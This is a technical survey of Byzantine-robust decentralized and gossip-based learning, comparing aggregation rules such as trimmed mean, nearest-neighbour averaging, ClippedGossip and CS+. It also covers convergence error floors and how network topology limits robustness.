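| Exact agreement, deterministic | Asynchronous | Any | Impossible | One silent node can keep the outcome open forever | Fischer and colleagues |
| Close numbers | Synchronous | None | 3f + 1 | Lists differ in up to f entries | Dolev and colleagues |
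| Close numbers | Synchronous | Signatures | 2f + 1 | Honest nodes must be a majority | Ghinea and Liu-Zhang |
| Close numbers | Asynchronous | None | 5f + 1 | Lists differ in up to 2f entries | Dolev and colleagues |
| Close numbers | Asynchronous | Reliable broadcast | 4f + 1 | Lists differ only in which values arrived | Abraham and colleagues |
| Close numbers | Asynchronous | Reliable broadcast and witnesses | 3f + 1 | Any two lists share n − f values | Abraham and colleagues |
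| Close vectors in the honest hull | Asynchronous | Reliable broadcast | (d + 2)f + 1 | The safe area must not be empty | Vaidya and Garg |
| Averaging agreement by MDA | Asynchronous | None | 6f + 1 | The tightest subsets must overlap enough to converge | El-Mhamdi and colleagues |
| Averaging agreement by RB-TM | Asynchronous | Reliable broadcast and witnesses | 3f + 1 | Any two lists share n − f vectors | El-Mhamdi and colleagues |
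| Close vectors near the honest ball | Synchronous | Consistent broadcast | 3f + 1 | Every three candidate balls share a point | Milentijević and Schmid |
| Close vectors near the honest ball | Asynchronous | Broadcast with a shared core of n − f vectors | 4f + 1 | Late messages leave less overlap between balls | Milentijević and Schmid |

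## Robust averaging with neighbours

Averaging agreement needs a link between every pair of nodes and often several exchanges per training step. Most methods for incomplete networks need less communication. Each node gossips only with its direct neighbours, usually once per step, and replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of a few bad models. The honest nodes' models then never match exactly, so the proofs must show that training works despite the differences.

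### The common loop

Nearly all of these methods repeat the same four steps. Honest node i

1. computes a gradient gᵢ on a random batch at its current model;
2. updates its momentum, a running average of its own gradients, by mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ, with β between 0 and 1;
3. moves its model by −γmᵢ, where γ is the step length, and exchanges the result, xᵢ, with its neighbours;
4. mixes xᵢ with the vectors it received, using a robust rule, and takes the output as its new model.

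Some older methods leave out the momentum, but the main difference between them is the rule in step 4.

A link's mixing weight commonly depends on the larger of its two nodes' neighbour counts, so a Byzantine node can raise its weight by claiming to have few neighbours. As He and colleagues point out, this gains it little, because an honest node with four neighbours, for example, never gives any of them a weight above 1/5.

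A small example shows how the rules differ. A node holds 0, and its neighbours send 1, −1, 2 and 100, where the 100 comes from a Byzantine node. Each of the five values has weight 1/5, so the plain average is 20.4. If the node could delete the Byzantine link and add that link's weight to its own value's weight, it would get 0.4.

### Trimming each coordinate

ByRDiE (Yang and Bajwa, 2019) and its successor BRIDGE use the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. For each coordinate, a node discards the b largest and b smallest values, where b is the number of Byzantine neighbours it allows for. In the example, trimming removes −1 and 100 and returns 1. ByRDiE trains one parameter at a time, so one pass over a large model takes millions of exchanges, whereas BRIDGE updates all parameters at once.

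Proofs for trimming require dense connections and an honest majority around every node, as He and colleagues note. According to *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022), the theory of BRIDGE also assumes exact rather than noisy gradients, identically distributed data, and a loss that is bowl-shaped near the solution, and it gives no rate of convergence.

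Heavy trimming can prevent honest nodes from reaching agreement even when nobody attacks. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) gives an example with six honest nodes, three holding 0 and three holding 1. Each node has links to both others in its own group and to two nodes in the other group. Counting its own copy, it has three copies of its value and two of the other, so the median always returns its own value. The geometric median, Krum and a trimmed mean that discards two values from each end also leave every node at its starting value. A trimmed mean that discards only one value from each end moves the groups to 1/3 and 2/3.

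Wu and colleagues also tested the median, the geometric median and Krum on a random network of ten honest and two Byzantine nodes. The Byzantine nodes reversed the signs of their messages, and the honest nodes had different data. All three rules did poorly, although they work well with a central server.

### Screening by distance and loss

UBAR, which Guo and colleagues first called MOZI, screens models twice. As He and colleagues describe it, a node first shortlists the neighbours whose models are closest to its own. It then tests the shortlisted models on a random sample of its own data and keeps those whose loss is no higher than its own model's. If none passes, it keeps the one with the lowest loss. The update is

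xᵢ⁺ = αxᵢ + (1 − α) · (average of the models kept) − γ∇fᵢ(xᵢ),

where α is the weight on the node's own model and the last term is an ordinary gradient step.

The loss test rejects harmful models close to the node's own, but also honest models trained on different data. Suppose the node at 0 has data that favour −1, with loss (x + 1)². Its own loss is 1, and the shortlisted models 1, −1 and 2 have losses of 4, 0 and 9. The node keeps only −1 and discards the models of the two honest neighbours whose data differ from its own. The method therefore needs identically distributed data, and it was proposed without a convergence analysis, as He and colleagues note.

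A related method, *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026), adds a separate test for attacks that the loss cannot reveal. The paper considers 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine, that train in turn around a ring over noisy radio links. In the "hidden" attack, a Byzantine node sends the average of the honest models with one parameter changed greatly. The average carries less radio noise than any single honest model, so its loss tends to be very low. FedSharp therefore compares each model with the coordinate-wise median and divides the largest deviation in any parameter by the typical deviation. For the paper's MNIST model, ordinary noise gives a ratio of about 4.8, while changing a single parameter can give about 300. The node rejects any model with a ratio above 11.94, then averages the 33 models with the lowest loss among those that remain.

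FedSharp reached 93.5–94.9% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 29.4–38.1% for Basil, an earlier ring method that copies the single model with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10, FedSharp reached 32.8–48.8% and Basil 10.0–30.5%. Much of this advantage comes from handling noise rather than stopping attackers. Basil rejected all the random vectors that Byzantine nodes sent, and its accuracy fell about as much when there were no Byzantine nodes. FedSharp also has every node send its model to the next 66 nodes, which makes the ring close to a complete network.

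BALANCE, which Minghong Fang and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs no test data. A node accepts a neighbour's model only if

‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ ≤ c · e^(−κλ(t)) · ‖xᵢ‖,

where c and κ are constants and λ(t) grows as training proceeds. It then averages the accepted models and mixes the result with its own model. The limit tightens over time because honest models should grow more alike.

Because the limit is proportional to the length of the node's own model, shifting every model by the same amount can change which neighbours the node accepts, even though the distances between the models stay the same. In the running example the node is at 0, so the limit is 0 and it rejects every neighbour. If we add 10 to every value, a limit of 30% of the model's length admits the three honest neighbours at 11, 9 and 12. If the limit later falls to 11%, the node rejects the one at 12. The node also gives full weight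 to an attacker who stays within the limit.

### Dropping the farthest models

Nearest-neighbour averaging (NNA), by Farhadkhani and colleagues, is the distance-based shortcut to minimum-diameter averaging with momentum added. It assumes a complete network, which may be asynchronous. A node waits for n − f − 1 vectors, adds its own, and averages the n − 2f vectors closest to its own:

xᵢ⁺ = (1/(n − 2f)) · (sum of the n − 2f vectors closest to xᵢ, including xᵢ).

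The nodes exchange vectors through a signed broadcast that stops a Byzantine node from sending different vectors to different nodes.

In the running example, all five values have arrived and the node drops 100. If it gives the dropped value's weight to its own value, the result is 0.4. If it averages the four remaining values, as NNA does, the result is 0.5. NNA's weakness is that it always drops f vectors, whether or not they are Byzantine. If the attacker's vector is close to the node's own, the node instead drops the vector of an honest neighbour with unusual data.

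Iterative outlier scissor (IOS), by Wu and colleagues, works on incomplete networks. A node computes the weighted average of all the models it holds, discards the one farthest from that average, and repeats this until it has discarded as many models as it suspects Byzantine neighbours. It never discards its own model. The output is the weighted average of the models left,

xᵢ⁺ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ / Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ, summed over the models kept.

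In the example, the average is 20.4. The value 100 is 79.6 away from it, while the other values are at most 21.4 away, so 100 is discarded and the average of the remaining values is 0.5.

IOS uses symmetric mixing weights to avoid favouring well-connected nodes. On a chain A–B–C where every node averages equally over itself and its neighbours, repeated gossip gives B a weight of 3/7 in the final result and A and C only 2/7 each. Training then minimises the wrong mixture of losses, even if each node identifies every attacker. Wu and colleagues show that both this imbalance and any bias that attackers introduce add to the final error. Their proof also requires a more accurate mixing rule as the network grows. On a complete network with 100 honest nodes, the rule's output may miss the ideal average by at most 1/80 of the distance to the farthest honest model.

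### Clipping around one's own model

ClippedGossip, by He and colleagues, discards nothing. It is centered clipping with the node's own model as the reference point and a radius τᵢ:

xᵢ⁺ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (xᵢ + Clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ)), where Clip(z, τ) = z · min(1, τ/‖z‖).

A distant honest neighbour still pulls the node in the right direction, but less strongly. However extreme an attacker's message is, it can move the node by at most the attacker's mixing weight times the radius.

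Centring aggregation on the node's own model also helps when attackers outnumber honest neighbours. He and colleagues placed five honest nodes with identically distributed data on a ring and gave each two Byzantine neighbours, so every node had an honest majority, counting itself. The trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood the attack. Adding an eleventh attacker left one node without that majority, and both methods then failed every time, while ClippedGossip still trained successfully.

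The choice of radius is the difficulty. The convergence proof uses

τᵢ = √( (1/bᵢ) · Σ Wᵢⱼ · E‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ), summed over honest neighbours only,

where bᵢ is the total weight of the node's Byzantine neighbours and E denotes the expected value. To compute this, the node would have to know which neighbours are honest, and then it could simply ignore the others. In the running example the formula gives √6, or about 2.45, and the node moves to 0.89.

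In practice, He and colleagues used either a fixed radius, 1 by default in their MNIST experiments, or an adaptive one, and the guarantee covers neither choice. To compute the adaptive radius, a node takes the closest models whose combined weight is at most 1 − b, then takes the square root of the weighted sum of their squared distances. In the example, those models are the node's own and the three honest ones, which gives a radius of about 1.1. He and colleagues say this rule gives values slightly below the theoretical radius, but in this example it gives less than half the theoretical value. They report that fixed radii from 0.1 to 10 performed similarly under three attacks and that the adaptive rule did well throughout.

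### Aggregating differences instead of models

Gaucher and colleagues place clipping and dropping in one framework. A node first subtracts each neighbour's model from its own and then applies a robust rule F to the differences:

xᵢ⁺ = xᵢ − η F(xᵢ − xⱼ, with weight wᵢⱼ, for all neighbours j).

If F is the weighted sum, this is ordinary gossip. Robustly averaging the models themselves would pull each node towards the typical model in its own neighbourhood, which can be far from the overall average on a sparse network.

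A good F must come close to the sum that the honest neighbours alone would give. Write zⱼ for the difference xᵢ − xⱼ. F is a (b, ρ)-robust sum if, whenever the Byzantine neighbours' total weight is at most b,

‖F − Σ wⱼzⱼ‖² ≤ ρ · b · Σ wⱼ‖zⱼ‖²,

with both sums over honest neighbours only. When all honest models agree, every honest difference is zero, so the right-hand side is zero and attackers cannot move anyone. A fixed clipping radius fails this test, because it lets an attacker keep pushing even then.

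Existing methods correspond to particular choices of F. On a complete network with equal weights, dropping the largest differences, up to a total weight of b, and summing the rest gives NNA. Clipping with the radius from the proof by He and colleagues gives ClippedGossip. Both have ρ = 4. The new rule, CS+, also clips, but its radius depends only on information available to the node. The radius is the largest τ such that neighbours at distance τ or more have a total weight of at least 2b. With equal weights and b set to allow for one attacker, this is the second-largest distance.

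In the running example the distances are 1, 1, 2 and 100, so the radius is 2. The node clips 100 to 2 and moves to (1 − 1 + 2 + 2)/5 = 0.8. Dropping the farthest value does better here, giving exactly 0.4, but an attacker who knows that rule would not send 100. If it sends −1.99 instead, the node discards the honest 2, which is now the farthest value.

| Rule | Attacker sends 100 | Attacker sends −1.99 |
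|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 20.40 | 0.00 |
| Coordinate-wise trimming | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Iterative outlier scissor | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Dropping the farthest | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| ClippedGossip with the proven radius | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| CS+ | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The attacker can move the result of the dropping rule up to 0.8 away from the target of 0.4, but that of CS+ only 0.4 away. Dropping does worse because the node loses an honest message and also keeps a false one. With CS+, honest neighbours with a total weight of at least b lie at or beyond the radius, so the attacker never moves the result more than some honest neighbours do. This is why ρ is 2 for CS+ and 4 for dropping. No rule can have a ρ below 1. Gaucher and colleagues reach 1 with a radius that depends on knowing who is honest, but it is not known whether a usable rule can do the same.

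Each exchange brings the honest models closer together but lets the attackers shift their average. In a complete network of 20 honest nodes and one Byzantine node, with a weight of 1 on every link, the paper's formulas guarantee that one exchange under CS+ cuts the honest models' mean squared distance from the true average to at most 0.2 of its initial value. Many exchanges in a row bring the models together, but the shift builds up, and the formulas guarantee only that it stays within about 0.65 of that initial value, so more gossip is not always better. The bounds hold only when b is small compared with the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph.

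The framework also allows for slow nodes. A node may proceed once the missing messages have a total weight of at most b, although this doubles ρ in the guarantee.

### Clipping as a dual method

Clipping also follows from a different view of gossip. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, start from the problem of minimising the sum of all the nodes' losses under the constraint that linked nodes hold equal models. In the standard dual form of this problem, each link has its own vector of multipliers λᵢⱼ, and gradient descent updates it by

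λᵢⱼ ← λᵢⱼ − η(xⱼ − xᵢ).

The multipliers for each link record how much has flowed across it. When nodes only need to average their starting values, each node's current value is its starting value plus its net inflow, so dual gradient descent is the same as ordinary gossip. Clipping the dual gradient limits the flow across each link. If the whole network uses one clipping radius, this method is ClippedGossip.

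If all nodes use the same clipping radius, both ends of an honest link clip equally, so their changes cancel and the honest average does not shift. With a suitable radius, the honest nodes' total squared distance from the true average never increases. However, the nodes must coordinate to set the radius, and they may never reach the same value. Suppose one honest node holds 1, all other honest nodes hold 0, and there are more Byzantine links than that node has honest neighbours. If every Byzantine node sends 0, the only nonzero differences are on the links of the node holding 1. The rule clips those differences to zero, so no honest node changes its value.

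If each node sets its own radius so that it clips twice the suspected number of Byzantine neighbours, the honest nodes converge to a common value, but that value may drift from the true average. In a simulation with 16 honest and two Byzantine nodes on a complete network, the network-wide radius gave the smallest total error even though the nodes never fully agreed. On a sparser grid-like network with two Byzantine neighbours per honest node, the network-wide radius stopped all communication.

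These guarantees cover averaging but not training, and the dual gradients can take a lot of computation for general losses. In the journal version, Gaucher, Hendrikx and Dieuleveut (2026) discuss wider uses of the dual approach but still prove convergence only for averaging.

### Convergence and the error floor

The proofs for training share three assumptions: the losses are smooth, the gradient noise has a variance of at most σ², and heterogeneity is limited. Here heterogeneity is ζ², a bound on the mean squared distance between one honest node's true gradient and the honest average at the same parameters. For NNA with momentum, n ≥ 11f and one exchange per step, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that after T steps the gradient of the average honest loss, at any honest node's model, has an expected squared length on the order of

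√( σ²(1 + f) / (nT) ) + (f/n)ζ².

The first part shrinks with more training, but reaching a given level takes 1 + f times as many steps as it would without attackers. Under this bound, 10 Byzantine nodes among 110 make training about eleven times longer. The leading term in He and colleagues' result for ClippedGossip gives the same factor on a complete network. With more exchanges per step and more gradients, NNA can tolerate any share of Byzantine nodes below one fifth.

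The second part is an error floor that more training cannot remove. Suppose the best value is 0 for the data on nine nodes and 10 for the data on a tenth. If all ten nodes are honest, the best compromise is 1, but if the tenth is Byzantine, the right answer is 0. The messages are the same in both cases, so any algorithm is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite a proof that no method can reduce the floor below the order of (f/n)ζ².

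The formula omits very large constants. The full theorem's upper bound on the error floor is about 33 million times ζ² when one node in eleven is Byzantine, and about 134 times ζ² when one in a hundred is. The theorem therefore shows how the error scales but gives almost no indication of its actual size.

Incomplete networks have higher floors. In the table, "gap" is the spectral gap of the honest subgraph, computed from the mixing weights for ClippedGossip and from the Laplacian for CS+. For CS+, δ is 4b divided by the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph and must be below 1.

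| Method | Network | Exchanges per gradient step | Order of the error floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNA | Complete | 1 | (f/n)ζ² |
| ClippedGossip, proven radius | Any with a connected honest subgraph | 1 | bζ²/gap² |
| CS+ | Any with δ < 1 | 1 | ζ²/(gap²(1 − δ)²) |
| CS+ | Any with δ < 1 | About 1/(gap(1 − δ)) | δζ²/(gap(1 − δ)) |

ClippedGossip's guarantee also requires b to be at most on the order of gap². One of He and colleagues' test networks, a small grid with wrapped edges, has a gap of 0.131, so dividing by gap² multiplies the floor by 58. The single-exchange bound for CS+ stays above zero when there are no attackers, unlike ClippedGossip's, so the CS+ bound is probably loose for small b. Extra exchanges between gradient steps remove this defect but add traffic.

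### Why momentum matters

Without momentum, the floor for NNA is on the order of (f/n)(σ² + ζ²). The extra σ² arises because random batches scatter the honest models even when all nodes have the same data, and an attacker can hide within that scatter. Momentum averages the noise over many batches. If the model is held fixed, the variance of the running average settles at 1/19 of a single gradient's variance with β = 0.9, and at 1/199 with β = 0.99. This leaves attackers less scatter to hide in, and the σ² part of the floor disappears as training continues.

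Momentum does not reduce ζ², because differences between the nodes' data persist from batch to batch. The running average also contains gradients from older models, which may point the wrong way by the time a node uses them. Without a server, the honest nodes' models can drift apart and produce different gradients, which makes their momentum vectors drift apart too and pushes the models further apart. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that a small enough step length limits both kinds of drift.

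In He and colleagues' analysis, momentum also slightly speeds up gossip training when there are no attackers. The proof for IOS does not include momentum, so its error floor contains a σ² term, which Wu and colleagues say adding momentum could remove.

### Comparisons on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Farhadkhani and colleagues compared NNA with ClippedGossip, BRIDGE and the averaging-agreement method of El-Mhamdi and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, they trained a small image classifier on a complete network of 16 nodes, three of them Byzantine, with moderately different data at each honest node. To imitate an asynchronous network, they made the Byzantine messages always arrive first. The Byzantine nodes used four standard attacks:

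- "A little is enough" shifts the honest average by a small multiple of the honest models' standard deviation.
- "Fall of empires" sends a scaled and reversed copy of the honest average.
- Sign flipping reverses the attacker's own update.
- Label flipping trains on wrong labels.

NNA with momentum almost matched training without attackers in all four cases. ClippedGossip did about as well under label flipping, but under sign flipping and "fall of empires" its accuracy fell to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. BRIDGE and the averaging-agreement method ended near 10% under every attack, even though the averaging-agreement method computed 20 times as many gradients. The authors report the same pattern on MNIST with 26 nodes, five of them Byzantine.

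The comparison favours NNA, which ran with momentum β = 0.99, while ClippedGossip had β = 0.9 and a fixed clipping radius, and the other two methods had no momentum. This makes it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the mixing rule. The theorem also does not cover this result, since it would require at least 33 nodes to tolerate three Byzantine ones with a single exchange per step.

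He et al. found that ClippedGossip performed best of the methods they tried. They trained on MNIST over two sparse networks, of nine and ten honest nodes, with two attackers, and the honest nodes held different data. ClippedGossip beat the geometric median, the trimmed mean and UBAR across all the attacks, and the geometric median came second. They did not test NNA.

A later comparison by Gaucher and colleagues removes some of these differences. They used momentum with every method, used the adaptive radius for ClippedGossip, and tuned the strength of each attack separately for each victim. The tuning matters most for rules that drop models, because these rules discard every message from a crude attack, and the test then measures training without attackers. On MNIST, with 26 honest nodes in two linked groups, CS+ held up well under every attack. An attack aimed at the network's weakest links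 degraded the performance of ClippedGossip, IOS and the dropping rule behind NNA. On CIFAR-10, with 16 honest nodes, changes in the training loss did not always affect test accuracy. Each of these training experiments used only one random seed.

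## How the shape of the network limits robustness

On some networks, no aggregation rule can protect the honest nodes, because too few links join one part of the network to another. Older theory identifies these networks by counting the links between groups of nodes, while newer theory uses the spectral gap and algebraic connectivity.

### Counting links between groups

*Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) identifies the networks in which honest nodes can reach a common number through repeated local updates. Each node remembers only its current number. In every round it sends that number to its neighbours and computes a new one from what it receives. The honest nodes' new numbers must stay within the range of their previous ones. One such algorithm is a trimmed mean in which a node never discards its own number.

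Suppose 20 honest nodes form a ring and one Byzantine node, the hub, is linked to all of them. Ten consecutive nodes hold 0 and the other ten hold 1. Each node must stay within the range of the honest values. The hub sends −1 to the nodes holding 0 and 2 to the nodes holding 1. A node at either end of the group holding 0 receives 0 from one ring neighbour, 1 from the other and −1 from the hub. If the hub is Byzantine, the honest values run from 0 to 1 and the node must not go below 0. If the neighbour holding 1 is Byzantine, they run from −1 to 0 and the node must not go above 0. The node can't rule out either case, so it stays at 0. Nodes further inside the group receive two 0s and a −1, and they must also stay at 0 in case the hub is Byzantine. The other group stays at 1 for the same reasons, so the two groups never agree.

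The general condition rules out such splits. It applies to any two separate, non-empty groups chosen from the nodes left after any f or fewer are set aside. At least one node in one of the two groups must have f + 1 or more incoming links from outside its own group, not counting links from the nodes set aside. With the hub set aside, no node in either arc has more than one such link, but the condition requires two. Vaidya and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this kind works on a network that violates the condition, and that trimming works on every network that meets it.

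It follows that n must exceed 3f, as in a complete network, and that every node needs at least 2f + 1 incoming links. In Part II of their report, Vaidya and colleagues restate the condition more intuitively. After the removal of any set of up to f nodes, and then any choice of up to f of the remaining incoming links at each node, some remaining node must still have a path to all the others. In asynchronous networks, n must exceed 5f, as it must for trimming in a complete network, and each node needs 3f + 1 incoming links.

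Heath LeBlanc and colleagues published a closely related condition in 2013. They call a network r-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside it. In a (2f + 1)-robust network, trimming succeeds even when every honest node has f Byzantine neighbours.

A network can have many links and still fail these conditions. A d-dimensional hypercube has 2ᵈ nodes, each with one link along each dimension. Cutting it in half along one dimension leaves each node with a single link to the other half, so the network fails for f = 1, even with 1,024 nodes and ten links per node. If one half holds 0 and the other 1, each node trims away the only different number it receives, and the halves never agree, even without an attack. Vaidya and colleagues also give an example with seven nodes in a circle, each sending to the next five. Every node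 receives messages from all but one of the others, yet the network fails for f = 2.

A "core network" meets the condition with far fewer links than a complete network. Its 2f + 1 core nodes are all linked to one another, and every other node is linked to each core node. For 20 nodes and f = 1, it needs 54 links, while a complete network needs 190.

The conditions apply only to nodes that store just their current number. If nodes can also relay messages and remember earlier ones, agreement is possible whenever n exceeds 3f and the network stays connected after any 2f nodes are removed. The ring with a hub meets these requirements for f = 1, as does the 1,024-node hypercube for f = 4. However, relaying messages creates heavy traffic.

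### A Byzantine node that simulates a clique

A clique is a group of nodes that all have links to one another. He and colleagues use two of them to show how little an attacker needs when the network has a bottleneck. Suppose cliques A and B have 100 honest nodes each and a single link between them, the bridge. One Byzantine node has a link to each clique. The nodes need to find the average of their numbers, and every node in A holds 0. There are two possible cases:

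- Every node in B also holds 0. The Byzantine node pretends to belong to another clique just like B, whose nodes all hold 1. The honest average is 0.
- Every node in B holds 1, and the nodes in the invented clique hold 0. The honest average is 0.5.

In both cases, A appears to have one link to a clique full of 0s and one to a clique full of 1s. A's nodes cannot tell which clique is real, so they must give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. The attacker is one of 201 nodes and controls two of the 9,903 links.

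The proof assumes that the nodes in A don't know who belongs to the network. If every node had a signing key on a public list, B's nodes could sign their numbers and send them across the bridge, but the invented clique could not. He et al. consider such a list unrealistic for general networks, and note that protocols based on signatures need traffic that grows with the square of the number of nodes.

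Robustness also depends on where the attackers are in the network, which counts of nodes and paths can miss. According to He and colleagues, earlier work on trimming required more separate paths between any two honest nodes than there are Byzantine nodes. A network of two cliques joined by one bridge does not meet this condition if there are any attackers, even if none is near the bridge. He and colleagues tested such a network with ten honest nodes, two attackers away from the bridge, and different data in each clique. ClippedGossip brought the cliques' models together, but the geometric median and the trimmed mean failed to do so because they discarded what came over the bridge.

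### Byzantine weight and the spectral gap

The guarantee for ClippedGossip replaces path counts with two numbers, the Byzantine weight b and the spectral gap of the honest subgraph. Let ρ be the root-mean-square distance of the honest models from their average. He and colleagues prove that, with a suitable clipping radius, one exchange leaves the honest models at a distance of at most

(1 − gap + c√b) · ρ

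from that same average, where c is a constant. Gossip reduces the distance in proportion to the gap, while clipping errors and false messages can add up to c√b. The bound guarantees progress only if c√b is smaller than the gap, so b must be below gap²/c². This is why the gap appears squared in the method's conditions and in its error floor.

For the two cliques of 100 nodes, the gap is about 0.0002 and the Byzantine weight b is about 0.01, more than 200,000 times the squared gap. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee here, where any guarantee would contradict the impossibility proof.

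To test the formula, He and colleagues attached two Byzantine nodes to the middle of a network of four honest nodes, two holding 0 and two holding 200, and varied the link weights. ClippedGossip's final error rose almost linearly with b/gap², and neither b nor the gap alone explained the pattern. The median and the trimmed mean had large errors even when b was small and the gap was large. The test supports the formula, but it used the clipping radius from the proof, which real nodes cannot compute.

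The same pattern appeared in training on a network of two cliques with 11 honest nodes in total. With the gap held fixed, accuracy fell sharply as the number of attackers rose to three. At the higher attacker counts, averaging all the honest models gave a worse model than averaging within either clique, because the two cliques had settled on different solutions.

The theorem is less helpful for deciding whether a particular network is safe. He et al. suggest that a gap of 0.35 with b = 0.1 is good enough, but they do not specify c, and Gaucher et al. describe the constant in this condition as large.

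### The spectral breakdown point

Gaucher and colleagues derive a sharper limit, using the algebraic connectivity instead of the squared gap. They count an algorithm as robust on a network if it always leaves the honest models closer to their true average than they were at the start, measured by mean squared distance. No algorithm can guarantee this on every network with a given b and a given algebraic connectivity if

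2b ≥ algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph.

The proof uses three cliques. Suppose each has 1,000 nodes, and each node also has one link to each of the other two cliques. One clique is entirely Byzantine, but the honest nodes don't know which. Clique 1 holds x, clique 2 holds y, and clique 3, the Byzantine one, sends x to clique 1 and y to clique 2.

This is the three-node argument against averaging agreement, with cliques in place of nodes. Clique 1 must keep x in case clique 2 is the Byzantine one, and clique 2 must keep y in case clique 1 is, so the honest nodes make no progress.

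Each honest node in this network has 1,000 honest neighbours and only one Byzantine neighbour, although a third of all nodes in the network are Byzantine. With a weight of 1 on every link, b is 1 and the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph is 2, exactly at the limit. Larger cliques would give each node more honest neighbours without changing either number, so a local honest majority, however large, is not enough for robustness.

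CS+, the clipping rule from the same paper, is robust whenever 4b is below the algebraic connectivity, so its guarantee covers values of b up to half the limit. The table applies both conditions to four honest subgraphs. Every link again has a weight of 1, so b is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours any honest node has.

| Honest subgraph | Algebraic connectivity | No general guarantee once b reaches | CS+ has a guarantee while b is below |
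|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network of 20 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Hypercube of any size | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two cliques of 10 with one bridge | 0.17 | 0.085 | 0.042 |
| Ring of 20 | 0.098 | 0.049 | 0.024 |

In the complete network, the limit allows at most nine Byzantine nodes alongside the 20 honest ones, which matches the usual requirement that fewer than a third be Byzantine. The guarantee for CS+ covers up to four. In the hypercube, one Byzantine neighbour reaches the limit. Adding dimensions doesn't raise this limit, because each node gains links but the connectivity stays at 2. On the ring, one Byzantine neighbour is about 20 times the limit. Giving every link a smaller weight would not help, because b and the connectivity would shrink in proportion.

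For each algorithm, the theorem proves only that there is at least one network with the same two numbers on which it fails, so other networks beyond the limit may still tolerate the Byzantine nodes. The ring of 20 with a Byzantine hub is far beyond the limit, since 2b is 2 and the connectivity is 0.098. Yet a relaying protocol can get all its honest nodes to agree on one list of starting values, and a robust rule applied to that list will give a result close to the honest average. Gaucher and colleagues point out that other measures of a network's shape might justify guarantees for more Byzantine nodes on particular networks. They leave open how the algebraic connectivity relates to r-robustness.

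CS+ is still guaranteed to tolerate far more attackers than some earlier methods. According to Gaucher and colleagues, the guarantee for iterative outlier scissor requires 8b√h to be at most the algebraic connectivity, where h is the number of honest nodes. On a complete network with 100 honest nodes, that allows one Byzantine node, whereas CS+ allows 24.

Their MNIST experiments on two linked groups of 13 honest nodes give some evidence that these thresholds matter in practice. This network has an algebraic connectivity of 16, so no general guarantee is possible once b reaches 8, and the guarantee for CS+ ends at b = 3. The researchers varied b from 1 to 11 and report that the theory correctly predicted the order in which the methods broke down, and that some methods, including the dropping rule behind NNA, failed before the limit.

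### Robust rules that fail without attackers

Robust rules can also block training on a poorly connected network that has no Byzantine nodes. He et al. tested this on a dumbbell network, which has two cliques of ten honest nodes each, joined by a single link. They compare it to continents that have dense internal networks but only one undersea cable between them. They trained on MNIST, giving one clique the digits 0 to 4 and the other the digits 5 to 9.

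The averaged model in the first clique stalled at 50% accuracy with the geometric median, the trimmed mean or UBAR, which is the accuracy of a model that recognizes only half the digits. The node at the end of the bridge receives nine models from its own clique and one from the other. The rule rejects that one model as an outlier because it was trained on different data, so the first clique gets no information about the digits it is missing. ClippedGossip, which doesn't reject any models, did as well as plain gossip.

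The researchers tried two remedies:

- **Adding one link.** A second, randomly placed link between the cliques raised the spectral gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286. ClippedGossip and plain gossip converged faster, but the other three rules stayed at 50%, because two foreign models are still a small minority.
- **Bucketing.** Each node sorts the models it receives into random pairs, averages each pair, and applies its rule to the averages. A foreign model then stands out less, because half of the average comes from another model. This took the trimmed mean above 50%, although it stayed behind ClippedGossip. The geometric median gained only one percentage point, and UBAR hardly changed.

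All the rules exceeded 50% only when the two were combined. Better connectivity therefore helps only if the rule uses some of the new information.

When both cliques had the same mix of digits, every rule reached good accuracy, but that does not show that the cliques agreed. On CIFAR-10 with identically distributed data, the geometric median and the trimmed mean gave over 80% accuracy when the researchers averaged the models within one clique, but less than 30% when they averaged the models of all 20 nodes. Each clique had found its own good solution, and averaging two good neural networks can produce a bad one. With ClippedGossip, the average over all nodes was at least as accurate as the average within each clique. The researchers ran each MNIST setting only once, but a gap as wide as the one between 50% and normal accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance.

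### Slow convergence on sparse networks

Even when a method is robust, a sparse network can delay the speedup from sharing work among many nodes. Gossip training reaches the full speedup only after an initial phase in which differences between the nodes' models dominate the error. Li, Cao and Song (2026), in *Improving the Robustness-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning over Sparse Networks*, put the length of this phase for existing Byzantine-robust gossip methods on the order of 1/gap⁶. On a ring, doubling the number of nodes cuts the spectral gap to about a quarter, so this bound grows by a factor of about 4,000.

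BRED builds on Exact Diffusion, a gossip method that corrects the bias caused by differences between the nodes' data. Adding a robust rule to Exact Diffusion does not work well on its own, because the errors the rule lets through can accumulate in the correction, so BRED updates the correction in smaller steps. When the Byzantine fraction δ is small, the initial phase shortens to the order of 1/gap², and doubling the number of nodes in a ring lengthens it by a factor of 16 instead of 4,000. When δ is larger, part of the bound still grows as δ²/gap⁶, but adding momentum reduces that part to δ²/gap⁴.

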